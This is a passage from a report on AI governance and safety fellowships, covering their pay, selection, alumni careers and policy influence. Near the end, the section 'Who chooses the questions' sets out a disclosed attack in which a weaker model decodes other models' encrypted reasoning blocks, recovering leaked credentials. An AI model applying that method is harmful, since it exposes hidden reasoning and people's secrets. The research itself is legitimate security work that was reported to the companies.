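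The Washington fellowship runs on the same dates as the London one and pays $21,000. Fellows need the right to work in the United States, and people who already work in a government office may be able to participate part-time, according to GovAI's *DC Winter Fellowship 2027*. London is the better option for people without US work rights, because GovAI can sponsor a three-month visa there.

### An evening course for officials

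GovAI also teaches people who already work in government. Its US AI Policy Program ran for 12 weeks from September to December 2026 and was free. Each week, participants did three hours of reading and attended a two-hour evening session, either online or at GovAI's Washington office. Congressional and executive branch staff, military personnel and think tank researchers could apply, even if they didn't already work on AI. Fellows on government placements, such as those from Horizon or TechCongress, were also eligible.

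GovAI says participants must attend at least nine sessions, write a short memo or op-ed, and pass an oral exam before they can list the course on a résumé. The course covers how companies develop AI systems, what chips and energy they need, and what laws Congress and the states have proposed. That should be enough for a congressional aide to notice when a lobbyist's claim is implausible. An earlier online version had 16 graduates in 2025, and 90% of those who answered a survey said they would strongly recommend it. This suggests they enjoyed the course, but a survey like this can't measure whether it made them better at their jobs.

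### Two projects and what became of them

Iyngkarran Kumar of the University of Edinburgh used a winter fellowship, most likely in 2025, to study how many AI models regulators would have to deal with. He and Sam Manning, a GovAI researcher, forecast how many models would exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25 computing operations and the threshold of 10^26 in the US AI Diffusion Framework, a set of export rules. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) estimated that between 103 and 306 models would exceed the EU threshold by the end of 2028.

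Kumar and Manning published the paper in April 2025, and it appeared as a poster at a workshop of ICML, a large machine learning conference. Their median forecasts were 165 models above the EU threshold and 81 above the American one. If the EU AI Office's safety unit kept its present staff of about 40, it would have roughly four models per person.

The American half of the forecast lost most of its practical use almost immediately, because the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the framework. The European half became more relevant. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that in April 2026 experts and EU governments were urging the European Commission to update its threshold, which dozens of models were about to pass, but the Commission hadn't committed to doing so. Kumar's forecast bears directly on that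 decision. There is no public sign that the Commission or any government has used it, although officials often read research without citing it.

Before his winter fellowship, Calvin Duff had spent a decade in the British Foreign Office, including a posting as vice-consul in Hong Kong, and had trained in Cantonese and written Chinese. During the fellowship, which he finished shortly before joining IAPS in 2026, he studied how Chinese online media discuss Western essays on transformative AI, meaning AI that could change society as much as the industrial revolution did. A government preparing to negotiate with China on AI safety would want to know this. But the project does not seem to have produced a publication, and there is no documented use of it by an official.

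Duff then became a senior fellow at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, according to IAPS's *2026 AI Policy Fellows*. For a fellow like him, the next job may well matter more than the paper. If he goes back to diplomacy, the Foreign Office will have someone who understands both China and AI, even if nobody reads his research.

GovAI's longer posts have a clearer link to policy. GovAI had 15 Research Scholars in 2025, who stay for a year. Some of its staff have gone on secondment to DSIT and to the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and Markus Anderljung, its director of policy and research, was a vice-chair in the drafting of the EU's code of practice for AI companies. Such direct work with policymaking institutions is hard to arrange for a newcomer who stays for 12 weeks.

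### RAND and security clearances

RAND, a large American nonprofit that does much of its research for government, offers a longer fellowship at its Center on AI, Security, and Technology. Fellows work full-time or part-time, usually for six months at first, and can extend to a total of three years. They must live in the United States or Britain and be eligible for a government security clearance. As of December 2025 the center was considering only applicants who wanted to work on AI security, technology policy and governance, or biosecurity, according to RAND.

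RAND's rule on clearance eligibility mainly ensures that it could sponsor a fellow for a clearance if a project required it. Eligibility alone doesn't give a fellow access to classified information. In the United States, an agency or contractor with classified work has to sponsor a person for a clearance, and the government then investigates the person's background. Even people with a clearance can see only the classified information they need for a particular task.

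A RAND fellow who gets a security clearance could work on questions that a GovAI fellow can't. For example, a study of how to protect model weights from foreign spies would be much better if its author could read intelligence on how those spies operate. The fellow might also get access to the government's classified tests of frontier models, if an agency wanted RAND's help with them. A clearance can also help a former fellow avoid months of vetting for their next job, since US agencies generally accept one another's clearances. It isn't clear how many RAND fellows get one.

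The rule also excludes most foreign researchers from RAND's US posts, and fellows who do classified work can't publish it.

RAND fellows may have a more direct connection to government through RAND's clients, who probably read the research they pay for. Under the fellowship's earlier name, fellows could spend up to one day a week on client-sponsored projects, according to the listing *Technology and Security Policy Fellows*. The same listing gives stipends of $40,000 to $200,000, presumably per year, for American fellows ranging from undergraduates to people in mid-career.

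### IAPS and Arcadia Impact

The IAPS fellowship is about as long as GovAI's. *Summer 2026 IAPS AI Policy Fellowship*, from On Think Tanks, lists it as a three-month, part-time contract, in Washington and remote, paying $15,000 to $22,000. The fellowship has grown quickly and now takes more senior fellows. It had 12 fellows in 2024, according to IAPS, and IAPS's *2025 AI Policy Fellows* lists 27, five of them senior. In 2026 there were 28, ten of them senior.

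One of those ten, Ben Carroll, already led AISI's work with national security bodies, and another had been a senior official in the US Army. A fellow who still works in government can use what they learn without changing employers. The cohort also includes undergraduates, so the average fellow is less experienced than these examples suggest.

Arcadia Impact, a nonprofit, runs an AI Governance Taskforce for mid-career and senior professionals who can't leave their jobs. Participants work remotely and unpaid in small teams for eight hours a week over 12 weeks. Each team writes a paper or policy brief with guidance from an expert. In summer 2026, according to Arcadia Impact, an expert from AISI guided a team that studied how governments could use scenarios to prepare for risks from frontier AI.

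| Programme | Length | Pay | Participants | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GovAI, London research track | 3 months, full-time | £12,000 | Early-career to experienced | Individual report, article or shorter piece |
| RAND | 6 months to 3 years | $40,000–$200,000 in the US (earlier listing) | Undergraduate to mid-career, eligible for clearance | Research for RAND, possibly some for clients |
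| IAPS | 3 months, part-time | $15,000–$22,000 | Undergraduates to senior officials | Policy research |
| Arcadia Impact | 12 weeks, 8 hours a week | None | Mid-career and senior | Team paper or brief |

### Where the alumni go

GovAI's 60% is a stricter measure than Horizon's retention of over 90%, because it counts only people who have settled into a longer-term AI governance role a year later. Most of the others are studying, hold temporary roles or work in other fields, in which GovAI includes technical AI safety. GovAI doesn't say how many alumni the figure covers. Recent fellows have gone to AISI, think tanks, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, so some of the 60% work for companies that governments are trying to oversee.

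The best independent data come from Christopher Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, which is based on 647 LinkedIn profiles of people from nine AI safety and governance fellowships. RAND and Arcadia weren't among the nine.

| Fellowship | Profiles | Did another fellowship before | Did another fellowship after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GovAI | 118 | 15 (12.7%) | 12 (10.2%) |
| IAPS | 12 | 4 (33.3%) | 0 |
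| All nine | 647 | 80 (12.4%) | 72 (11.1%) |

Twelve profiles are too few to say much about IAPS. The share who did another fellowship afterwards is probably an underestimate for all nine, since the profiles include people who hadn't yet finished.

Clay also estimated that about 80% of the 647 were working in AI safety, mostly at nonprofits, but called this a rough judgement made quickly and partly with AI tools. It may well be too high, because people who leave the field have less reason to mention a fellowship on LinkedIn, and Clay had no formal definition of working in AI safety. GovAI's figure also excludes temporary jobs, so the two estimates are compatible.

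In GovAI's surveys, around 90% of fellows say the fellowship was much more valuable for their long-term career than what they would otherwise have done, and alumni estimate on average that it increased their impact in AI governance by about 40%. Neither figure measures the counterfactual effect. It's hard to see how anyone could know the second number, and people who beat 200 other applicants would also have had good alternatives. Like Horizon, GovAI could check the effect by following the finalists it turned down and comparing their careers with those in the alumni database it has just built.

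### Who supervises the fellows

Supervision is the most likely limit on growth, because GovAI has plenty of applicants and says more funding is available for ambitious projects than ever before. It had 17 researchers at the end of 2025 and planned to host about 100 fellows in 2026, so it relies partly on outside supervisors.

Supervising fellows takes a modest amount of time. If a supervisor spends two hours a week on each fellow, 100 fellows need 2,400 hours over their 12 weeks, less than a year and a half of one person's full-time work. It is probably harder to find supervisors who know enough about chip exports or biological weapons to tell a fellow that their idea won't work. Governments and AI companies also want advice from such people, and AISI researchers who supervise fellows have less time to test models.

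Research managers ease the shortage of supervisors by doing all of a supervisor's work except judging the research. They are probably easier to find, since GovAI asks them for familiarity with US policy and good project management rather than a record of publications. Even so, the pool is small enough that people move between training others and being trained. In 2025 one IAPS fellow, Maria Kostylew, was also a research manager at MATS, a fellowship mainly for technical researchers. Longer programmes may produce more future supervisors, because someone who stays at RAND for three years has time to see which of their ideas were wrong.

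### More juniors than jobs?

A common criticism of these programmes is that they train more junior researchers than there are jobs for. At GovAI's placement rate, 100 fellows would fill about 60 longer-term jobs in AI governance within a year, around twice CAISI's entire staff, and GovAI is one of many programmes. Some fellows may take a second fellowship because they couldn't find a job. GovAI lists communications staff, programme managers and policy engagement professionals among the roles most in demand, which suggests that junior researchers are easier to find.

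One reply is that not all fellows need a new job, because many are experienced people who bring a new skill back to an existing career. One reader of Clay's analysis argued that a second fellowship isn't necessarily a failure, because some people need three months to change careers and others need six. GovAI also says there is "more important work to do than there are organizations to do it".

The last reply is partly a concession to the criticism. People can't earn a salary for important work until an organisation exists to employ them, which is presumably why GovAI now also supports people who want to found one. Governments most lack senior people and hybrid specialists, and three months of policy research won't turn a recent graduate into either. Adding places for mid-career specialists is therefore more valuable at the moment than adding places for juniors, and the growing number of senior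 fellows at IAPS is a sensible response.

Still, the evidence for a surplus is weak. Someone might take a second fellowship because they couldn't find a job or because they preferred the fellowship, and Clay's data doesn't show which. It would help if GovAI published how long its alumni looked for work and how many wanted a policy job but couldn't get one.

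## MATS and the AI companies' fellowships: who employs the technical researchers

GovAI and RAND mostly train people to study policy. MATS, Anthropic and OpenAI run fellowships for people who do experiments on AI models, the kind of researcher that AISI and CAISI need. MATS says three-quarters of its alumni work in the field, but its surveys don't reliably show how many work for governments and how many for AI companies. Anthropic has offered permanent jobs to over 40% of its fellows. The companies clearly gain staff from these programmes, and public bodies gain some too, though probably far fewer.

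### Twelve weeks at MATS

MATS is a nonprofit with offices in Berkeley and London. Its name used to stand for ML Alignment and Theory Scholars and now stands for Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security (MATS's *Frequently asked questions*). Its first full-scale cohort, in summer 2022, had 31 fellows and 7 mentors (MATS's *Summer 2022*). The summer 2026 cohort had 120 fellows and 100 mentors (MATS's *Summer 2026*). MATS moved to three cohorts a year in autumn 2026.

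Each fellow works full-time for 12 weeks on a research project under a mentor from an AI company, a nonprofit or a public body such as AISI. A research manager helps the fellow plan the project and make progress on it. Fellows can then apply for another 6 to 12 months of funded research, and MATS accepts over 80% of them, according to MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*.

MATS pays fellows in the winter 2027 cohort a stipend of $19,200 each, or $1,600 a week, up from $15,000 in summer 2026. It also covers housing, meals and travel, and gives each fellow a computing budget of up to $16,000 a month on technical tracks and $8,000 on the others. It pays for J-1 visas for foreign fellows who need them.

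Applications for that cohort closed on 6 September 2026, and the programme begins on 19 January. Applicants to the largest track, for experimental research, may have to take a coding test of three to five hours. Mentors then interview and rank candidates, candidates rank mentors, and MATS uses both rankings to match them. About 2,200 people applied for summer 2026 and about 120 got offers, according to *Where do MATS alumni go?*, an unsigned analysis of MATS's data. That is an acceptance rate of about 5.5%, twelve times GovAI's in 2025.

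The median MATS fellow is 27, about a fifth of fellows have no bachelor's degree yet, and about 15% already have a PhD, according to Ryan Kidd, who runs MATS. He gave these figures in January 2026 in *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast.

### What the alumni surveys can't show

In 2024 MATS surveyed people from its first four programmes, and 72 (46%) replied. Of those who replied, 49% had a job or internship in AI alignment or control, and 29% did alignment research independently. One person (1.4%) reported working on AI capabilities, meaning making models more powerful.

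About 85 people didn't reply. The share doing alignment work would be 36% rather than 78% if all of them had left the field, and 90% if all of them had stayed. The true share is probably nearer 90% than 36%, but people who leave a field have less reason to fill in a survey about it.

The capabilities figure is also uncertain. Two more alumni who worked on capabilities replied too late to be counted. Including them would have made the figure three of 74, but MATS thinks that would be misleading because the total would also have to include other late replies. Of the three, one worked on pretraining at Anthropic, one combined pretraining there with alignment, and one was at a startup incubator (MATS). Pretraining gives a model most of its abilities, so at least two alumni of a safety programme went on to help build more powerful models.

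A reader asked MATS how many alumni worked for AI companies in any role. MATS replied that alumni on the companies' safety teams had generally chosen "alignment/control", the same answer as alumni at nonprofits. It said it was looking into employers separately.

A second survey, in the third quarter of 2025, got 123 responses. In most cohorts, at least half of respondents said they worked for an AI safety organisation, and in some the share was four-fifths or more, but that category combines nonprofits and businesses. *Where do MATS alumni go?* warns that engaged and successful alumni were the most likely to respond. Asked how MATS had helped them, 32 mentioned research or technical skills, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. Who the mentors work for also matters if these connections and references are important to alumni.

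MATS's more recent figures cover all participants, but MATS compiled them itself. When applications for summer 2026 opened, it had trained 446 fellows and said about 80% worked in AI safety or security and about 10% had co-founded startups in the field. It now says 75% of those who participated before 2026 work in AI safety or security. The drop is small, and newer alumni may still be studying.

Of the 13 former fellows MATS quotes on its home page, three work at Anthropic, one works at AISI, and nine work at nonprofits or small companies. MATS chose them to attract applicants, so they aren't a representative sample. Still, everything else that is known is consistent with small organisations taking the most people, AI companies the next most, and governments a few.

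### What Anthropic and OpenAI offer

The Anthropic Fellows Program lasts four months and is open to people without previous research experience. Anthropic pays fellows $3,850 a week in the United States or £2,310 in Britain, plus about $15,000 a month for computing. Fellows need the right to work in the United States, Britain or Canada, because Anthropic doesn't sponsor visas. They join either a safety programme or an AI security programme, on the same terms.

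Anthropic's fellowship is harder to get into than MATS. *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic accepts about 1.6% of more than 2,000 applicants, which would be a little over 30 people.

Anthropic says over 80% of fellows in previous cohorts produced papers, though the version of its advertisement in the University of Chicago's *Anthropic Fellows Program* attributes this to just one earlier cohort. In one project, Winnie Xiao and Cole Killian found that AI agents could exploit $4.6 million worth of weaknesses in smart contracts, the programs that move money on a blockchain. Governments could use that result directly to assess how well AI can hack.

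In April, OpenAI (2026) announced a similar pilot, the OpenAI Safety Fellowship. It runs from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027, so it has no results yet. Fellows work with an OpenAI mentor, in Berkeley or remotely, and must produce substantial work, such as a paper, dataset or benchmark (a standard test for comparing models). Priority subjects include evaluation, the oversight of AI agents, privacy and severe misuse.

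| Programme | Length | Stipend | Computing | Model access |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATS, winter 2027 | 12 weeks | $1,600 a week, plus housing | Up to $8,000 or $16,000 a month | Depends partly on the mentor |
| Anthropic Fellows, 2026 | 4 months | $3,850 or £2,310 a week | About $15,000 a month | Mainly open-source models and public services |
| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | Nearly 5 months | Monthly; the announcement gives no amount | Computing support and API credits | No access to internal systems |

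Neither company gives its fellows access to unreleased models, which is what outsiders most lack. Anthropic's fellows mainly use models that anyone can download or pay to use. OpenAI's fellows get API credits for its models but can't use the company's internal systems. An AISI researcher who tests a model before release with its safeguards off has more access to it than a fellow at the company that built it.

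This restriction limits the research but makes the training more useful to other employers, because fellows who learn to work with open models can do the same work at a university or in government. Other researchers can also repeat the experiments.

The restriction matters more for some subjects than others. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that interpretability researchers can do excellent work on models slightly behind the frontier. He thinks research on whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one needs newer models, because the worrying behaviour may not appear in older ones. For researchers on subjects like that, access to newer models is a reason besides salary to take a permanent job at a company.

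### Pay in London

Anthropic pays its fellows £2,310 a week, which would come to about £120,000 over a full year. AISI pays its technical staff £65,000 to £145,000 a year, so a fellow earns at the rate of a fairly senior AISI researcher, but only for four months, or about £40,000 in all.

An experienced researcher would give up very little pay by choosing AISI over an Anthropic fellowship, but a newcomer would earn much more per week as a fellow. AISI pays £105,000 to £115,000 at Level 5, and its pension contribution of about £18,000 brings the total to at least £123,000, slightly more than the fellow's rate before any benefits. But Anthropic takes people with no research experience, and AISI would presumably start many of them at Level 3, on £65,000 to £75,000.

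MATS pays far less than either. Its stipend of $1,600 a week is equivalent to about £62,000 a year, just under AISI's lowest salary, although MATS also helps with housing. Many people at this stage are not looking for the highest pay, since 30% of alumni in the 2024 survey said they would have participated without any stipend.

Anthropic's fellowship pays about as well as AISI, but it can lead to a permanent job that pays several times as much. Anthropic tells applicants that it wants people who would be interested in working there full-time. Transformer reported seven-figure packages at the top AI companies, at least five times AISI's maximum. Those packages aren't the average for safety researchers, and many junior ones presumably earn less. Company staff can also receive shares, which AISI can't offer.

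### Do the companies drain the pool?

The strongest evidence that AI companies employ the technical researchers is how fast they hire. Kidd said that Anthropic's alignment science team was tripling every year, while FAR.AI, a nonprofit, was doubling. Larkin notes that a place at MATS often leads to a job at an AI company, and Anthropic's own fellowship lets it see someone work for four months before making an offer. If a cohort has about 30 people and 40% get offers, Anthropic has chosen about 12 researchers before anyone else could interview them.

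The companies may also hire the people governments would find hardest to replace. According to Kidd, organisations that hire safety researchers have money and vacancies but find it extremely hard to hire people who are good enough. Fast-growing teams especially want people who can soon lead others, since some managers at the AI companies have 10 to 20 direct reports. Public bodies need the same people, and losing one affects a public body with 30 staff more than it affects Anthropic.

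Losing researchers to companies matters less if governments couldn't have employed them anyway. If 75% of MATS's first 446 fellows work in the field, that is about 335 people. AISI's technical team, CAISI and the EU AI Office's safety unit together employ about half that many. Most fellows who joined companies probably didn't turn down government jobs to do so.

The companies also pay for training that some public bodies couldn't afford. An Anthropic fellow in the United States costs about $127,000 in stipend and computing over four months, not counting the mentor's time. A cohort of 30 would cost $3.8 million, nearly two-fifths of the $10 million that Congress gives CAISI each year. AISI could pay for the same cohort with about 4% of its budget, so it has less reason to leave the training to companies.

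AI companies may contribute more by providing mentors than by providing money. In the 2024 survey, 72% of alumni called mentorship the most valuable part of MATS or a significant part of its value. MATS found that the best mentors had experience and enough time, and that several of them were safety researchers at AI companies. A researcher who joins Anthropic and mentors a few fellows a year is not entirely lost to the wider field. Nina Panickssery, for instance, was a MATS fellow in 2023 and then joined Anthropic. She has since mentored MATS cohorts and is now listed as a possible mentor for Anthropic's fellows.

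Without the fellowships, the companies would still want as many researchers and would have to take more of them from universities, nonprofits and AISI. The fellowships therefore probably leave more researchers for everyone else, provided that most fellows wouldn't otherwise have entered the field. Nobody has tested whether they would have, though MATS and Anthropic, like Horizon and GovAI, could do so by following up the finalists they turned down.

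### Moves in both directions

Individual careers show that the traffic isn't all one way:

- Joseph Bloom went from MATS to AISI, where he is head of model transparency. His mentor at MATS was Neel Nanda, then at Google DeepMind, so a company researcher helped to train a senior government one.
- Jay Bailey went through MATS, worked on evaluations at AISI, and is now at Arcadia Impact, a nonprofit.
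- Johannes Treutlein began a PhD at the University of California, Berkeley, after MATS and has worked at Anthropic since 2024.
- Jade Leung and Paul Christiano, both formerly of OpenAI, took senior posts at AISI and CAISI.
- Collin Burns, whom Anthropic was still listing as a possible mentor when it advertised its 2026 fellowship, left to run CAISI and lost the job after four days.

The people who moved from companies to government were mostly senior and took influential jobs. This supports the companies' defenders, since Leung and Christiano brought knowledge that no fellowship could have taught them. But such moves depend on governments wanting these people, as Burns's removal shows.

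Some fellows add to public capacity without joining a public body. Marius Hobbhahn runs Apollo Research, a London organisation that tests AI models, and says it "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS". Another former fellow, Quentin Feuillade-Montixi, worked as a contractor for METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, and evaluated GPT-4 for it before the model's release. Governments can hire such organisations as contractors or use their findings.

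### Who chooses the questions

Critics can also object that companies shape what young researchers study. Anthropic requires projects to fit its research priorities, and its staff supervise them, so a fellow there is unlikely to spend four months checking whether Anthropic keeps its promises. OpenAI invites applications from social scientists and privacy specialists as well as computer scientists, but it still chose the priority areas and the fellows.

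MATS is more independent. A committee of 20 to 40 senior researchers and leaders rates mentor applicants, and its ratings largely determine which subjects get places. In January 2026 about 27% of the programme was evaluations, 26% interpretability, 18% oversight and control, 12% the study of AI agency, 10% governance and 9% security. Kidd said the committee had tended to rate governance researchers relatively low, though it includes many of them. He said MATS adds some mentors itself because the committee may be biased. He also argued that other programmes, such as GovAI's and Horizon's, already cover governance.

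This mix suits AISI reasonably well, because evaluation is its main work. It is less helpful to the EU AI Office, which needs people who can judge whether a company protects its model weights properly, because only 9% work on security.

MATS fellows publish work that is awkward for the companies. In August 2026 Alexander Panfilov, Joachim Schaeffer and colleagues showed how to read the private reasoning of models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The companies hide this reasoning by sending it to customers in encrypted blocks. The researchers gave a block from a strong model to a weaker one from the same company, which decoded it and printed the text. They recovered 182 passwords and other credentials from blocks that developers had posted online without knowing what was in them. They told the companies before publishing and suggested fixes. So having company employees as mentors doesn't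 stop fellows from attacking the companies' products. It may still make some subjects less common, but that is much harder to detect because nobody publishes a list of the projects that fellows decided not to propose.

### How governments could hire more of them

AISI already hosts MATS fellows, so it can watch people work before recruiting them, as Anthropic does. Vetting remains an obstacle for foreigners. A researcher who came to London for MATS and stayed for the longest extension would have lived in Britain for about 15 months, less than the two years that a Counter Terrorism Check usually requires. An AI company could give that person a permanent job on its most important projects without waiting for government vetting.

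## The FAS fellowship and the AI–Nuclear Policy Accelerator: short programmes for experts and officials

MATS and the AI companies train researchers full-time for months, but two shorter American programmes let people keep their jobs. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a nonprofit that helps scientists shape policy, teaches subject experts how to get an idea adopted by government. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, teaches people who work on nuclear weapons policy how AI works. Both programmes are cheap and reach people who would not take a year off for a fellowship. Their publications mostly describe who took part and what participants produced, so it is hard to tell whether the programmes helped anyone make better decisions.

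### Five hours a week at FAS

The FAS fellowship is for early- and mid-career people who know a subject such as machine learning, cyber security or law but have little policy experience. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *AI Safety Policy Entrepreneurship Fellowship*, the current round runs from 30 September 2026 to 28 February 2027 and takes about five hours a week. Fellows get $5,000, or about $50 an hour, plus some travel expenses. Each must publish a policy memo on a problem with frontier AI and plan how to persuade the people who could act on it.

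Fellows meet as a group twice a month and see an FAS mentor once a month. FAS also planned a four-day retreat in California in November and an event in Washington in the last week of February, where fellows would present their memos to policymakers. The fellow with the most specific and practical memo and plan may get another $1,000. The prize doesn't depend on anyone adopting the idea. That is sensible because laws and budgets rarely change within five months.

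More than 3,700 people applied for the 2026 fellowship, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026). The first cohort, in 2025, had six fellows. Even if the new one is three times as large, fewer than one applicant in 200 got a place. FAS had only 23 days between the application deadline and the start of the fellowship, so it can't have spent long on most applications. The new fellows' subjects include testing models for government use, protecting against biological threats, and training the workforce needed to keep AI systems safe.

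### From an idea to a proposal

*Policy Ideas for a Safer AI Future* (Stephenson, Langevin and Gerhardt, 2025) defines policy entrepreneurship as giving experts the tools, guidance and contacts to work on their ideas directly with policymakers. In practice, much of the work is making an idea specific enough for an official to accept or reject.

Suppose a security researcher thinks that someone independent should check the government's classified tests of frontier models. No agency can adopt that as it stands. A 2026 memo from the Federation of American Scientists about the executive order of June 2026 works out what the idea would involve:

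1. The decision: the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) alone decides which models count as "covered frontier models", whose developers the government then asks for early access. The NSA also helps to write the benchmarks behind that decision.
2. The people: federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, could run the tests. They already have secure buildings and staff who do classified work.
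3. The legal route: the Pentagon could assign the work under its existing agreements with the centres.
4. The procedure: a centre would test the model and report whether it exceeds each threshold, and the NSA's director would still make the final decision.
5. The cost: $30–75 million in the first year and $20–50 million a year after that, or a one-year pilot if the money isn't there.

A fellow would also have to work out whom to approach at the Pentagon and the NSA, and in what order.

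The Pentagon, which includes the NSA, would pay the proposed research centres, so they would be independent of the AI companies but less independent of the NSA, whose decisions they would inform. The first year would also cost at least three times as much as Congress gives CAISI. The plan is specific enough for an official to spot both problems quickly.

### A plan for a bigger CAISI

The 2025 fellows published six memos, on subjects including AI in nuclear command systems, Defense Department benchmarks, and grants to help state and local governments deal with AI. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, published in June 2025, is the easiest to follow through Congress. The fellow who wrote it thought CAISI did rigorous work but lacked the money and authority to deal with extreme risks, and proposed a much larger "CAISI+". A year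 later the House science committee approved H.R. 9363, which would establish CAISI in law.

| | Fellow's memo, June 2025 | H.R. 9363, June 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yearly budget | $67–155 million, plus $155–275 million to set up | Up to $20 million |
| Staff | 80–150 technical staff, with special hiring rules and competitive pay | Up to 15 experts outside the normal rules on hiring and pay |
| Link to the president | Director becomes the main adviser on AI risks to the president and the National Security Council | Director can send assessments straight to the National Security Council |
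| Period authorised | Five years at first, then permanent for core functions | Funding for fiscal 2027 to 2032 |

The memo and the bill are similar in design, but the memo's budget is several times larger. That budget was not extravagant, since AISI's £66 million (about $89 million) a year falls within its range. The memo also included a computing facility secure enough to protect model weights from foreign governments. AISI's experience suggests the facility would be useful mainly if companies agreed to hand over their weights.

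The bill should not be credited to the memo, because Obernolte's plan built on recommendations from a House task force he had co-led in the previous Congress, according to MeriTalk. In 2024, before the fellowship existed, a Senate committee approved a version of another bill to establish the centre, and four senators reintroduced that bill in February 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center*. The fellow's memo mentions earlier bills in both chambers. IAPS also lists the memo among its research, so the fellow might have written something similar without the fellowship.

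The larger budget came closest to success in the Great American AI Act, the discussion draft that would have given CAISI $100 million a year. But the draft would also have stopped states from regulating the development of frontier models. According to Transformer, most Democrats found that provision too broad, which left the draft with almost no chance in this Congress. Even a perfect case by the fellow for CAISI's budget could have failed because of the dispute over state law in the same bill.

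Under the memo's timetable, CAISI+ would reach full strength about 18 months after publication, in December 2026. By then, Congress had passed none of these bills, and CAISI still had only about 30 people.

*Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*, another Federation of American Scientists memo from the same cohort, did better, at least in theory. It recommended making interpretability a priority in the national plan for AI research. The White House budget office could then tell agencies to follow the plan, DARPA and the NSF could request money for it, and Congress could provide the funds.

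About six weeks later, the administration promised in its *AI Action Plan* to make interpretability a priority in the research plan and told DARPA to start a programme with CAISI and the NSF. AI Forge, which those three bodies began planning in 2026, is very probably the result, since it covers the same subjects. In *What's Progress and What's Not in the Trump Administration's AI Action Plan* (2025), FAS welcomed the action plan and pointed readers to the memo.

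This is a better outcome than most memos achieve, but many people had already asked for the same thing. In its comments to the White House, FAS had asked for work on explaining AI systems. According to MacKenzie's *White House Releases AI Action Plan*, Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, had also proposed interpretability research. The memo may have helped officials work out the details, but the White House would probably have backed interpretability without it.

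### The accelerator for nuclear specialists

IST's programme starts with people who already have access to decision-makers. The Andrew Carnegie AI–Nuclear Policy Accelerator was due to run from March to December 2026 on a $400,000 grant from the Carnegie Corporation of New York, a foundation. That is about $15,000 a member, a tenth of what Horizon pays for a year of one middle-level fellow. The Institute for Security and Technology's *IST Launches the Andrew Carnegie AI–Nuclear Policy Accelerator* (2026) describes the main parts:

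- A five-day course in the San Francisco Bay Area, where members meet AI researchers and see how people build and test AI systems.
- Monthly online seminars on subjects where AI and nuclear weapons meet.
- "Policy labs", in which small groups produce a tool or framework that a government could use. The exercises cover early warning of an attack, crisis communications, and checking whether countries are keeping to arms agreements.

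Accelerator members usually have at least seven to ten years' experience and keep their jobs throughout the programme. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) selected them partly for how close they are to decisions. It chose 26 from over 100 applicants, according to its *Meet the Andrew Carnegie AI-Nuclear Policy Accelerator Inaugural Cohort* (2026). Fourteen work directly for US government departments or the armed forces, including four on the Joint Staff, which supports the country's most senior military officers. Most of the others come from nuclear laboratories, research centres and nonprofits. One member works in NATO's nuclear policy directorate, and another at the State Department centre that manages secure communication lines with other countries.

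An FAS fellow has to find officials who will listen, while many accelerator members are such officials or work closely with them. A small improvement in what these members know could therefore matter more than a good memo from an outsider. But IST risks selecting people who already know and care about AI, because busy officials with no interest in it are unlikely to apply.

### What a week of training can do

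Suppose a company offers the Pentagon an AI system that looks for missile launches in satellite images and claims it is 99% accurate. An officer with no training might find that impressive. After the course, she might ask how often the system mistakes a harmless image for a launch. If the rate is 1% and the system checks 1,000 harmless images a day, it will raise about ten false alarms daily. She might also ask how many real launches were in the training data, whether anyone has tried to fool the system, and what operators do when they disagree with it.

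She can ask these questions without having to build anything, and they may be enough to delay a bad purchase or get a proper test written into the contract. A trained official can also tell when she needs an expert, which is useful in an agency that has a few experts but doesn't know what to ask them.

She still couldn't run the test herself. Building a realistic one takes months, a team with the right skills, and access to the system and possibly to secret data. She also can't discuss classified details with most of the engineers she met in California, so she would have to work out alone how their lessons apply to her systems. Training doesn't give her authority either. If a general wants the system anyway, her doubts may only be noted in a briefing.

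The teachers could also have conflicts of interest. People who build AI systems know the most about them, but some work for companies that hope to sell to the Pentagon. In five days, participants might pick up a company's view of its own product without learning how to question it. Including independent evaluators and academic researchers among the teachers would reduce this risk.

### Senior civil servants at Imperial

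Imperial College London's fellowship gives officials more time with researchers. In 2025, its third year, it took 20 senior civil servants from 16 British departments, according to the Imperial Policy Forum's *Empowering civil service leaders to harness AI’s potential* (2025). Over nine months, each fellow designed a research project with an academic mentor, and the group met in person four times.

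The project subjects came mostly from the fellows' own work. Examples in the Imperial Policy Forum's *From Theory to Practice* include using language models to summarise research for government, making AI explainable enough for safety-critical uses, and estimating how AI will change the civil service. A few projects dealt with Britain's AI capability or with regulation, but the main subject was how government should use AI. The AI Policy Fellowship therefore adds less to AI security research than its name might suggest.

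The long format suits a subject that changes quickly. At the last session, a professor explained how far reasoning models had developed since the fellowship began. At the pace of early 2026, the length of cyber tasks a model can finish would almost quadruple in nine months. An official who took only a week's course at the start would be badly out of date by the end. IST's monthly seminars can also help officials keep up.

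The mentors also learn something. Ahmed Fetit, who advised a fellow, said their conversations had shown him how new technology could affect the health service in the long term, as well as the immediate difficulties of introducing it. An official who knows a researcher like him can call him when a new problem comes up, and this continuing contact may be the most lasting benefit for both.

### Countries without an AI institute

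Training is one of the few options open to a government that can't afford a body like AISI. Strathmore University in Kenya started an AI Policy Fellowship in 2025, according to *Launch of AI Policy Fellowship* by CIPIT, the university's centre for technology law. The fellowship is for policymakers, regulators and officials who work on technology rules, public sector AI projects or data policy. AI Safety Asia, a nonprofit, works to address the same lack of capacity in Asian governments.

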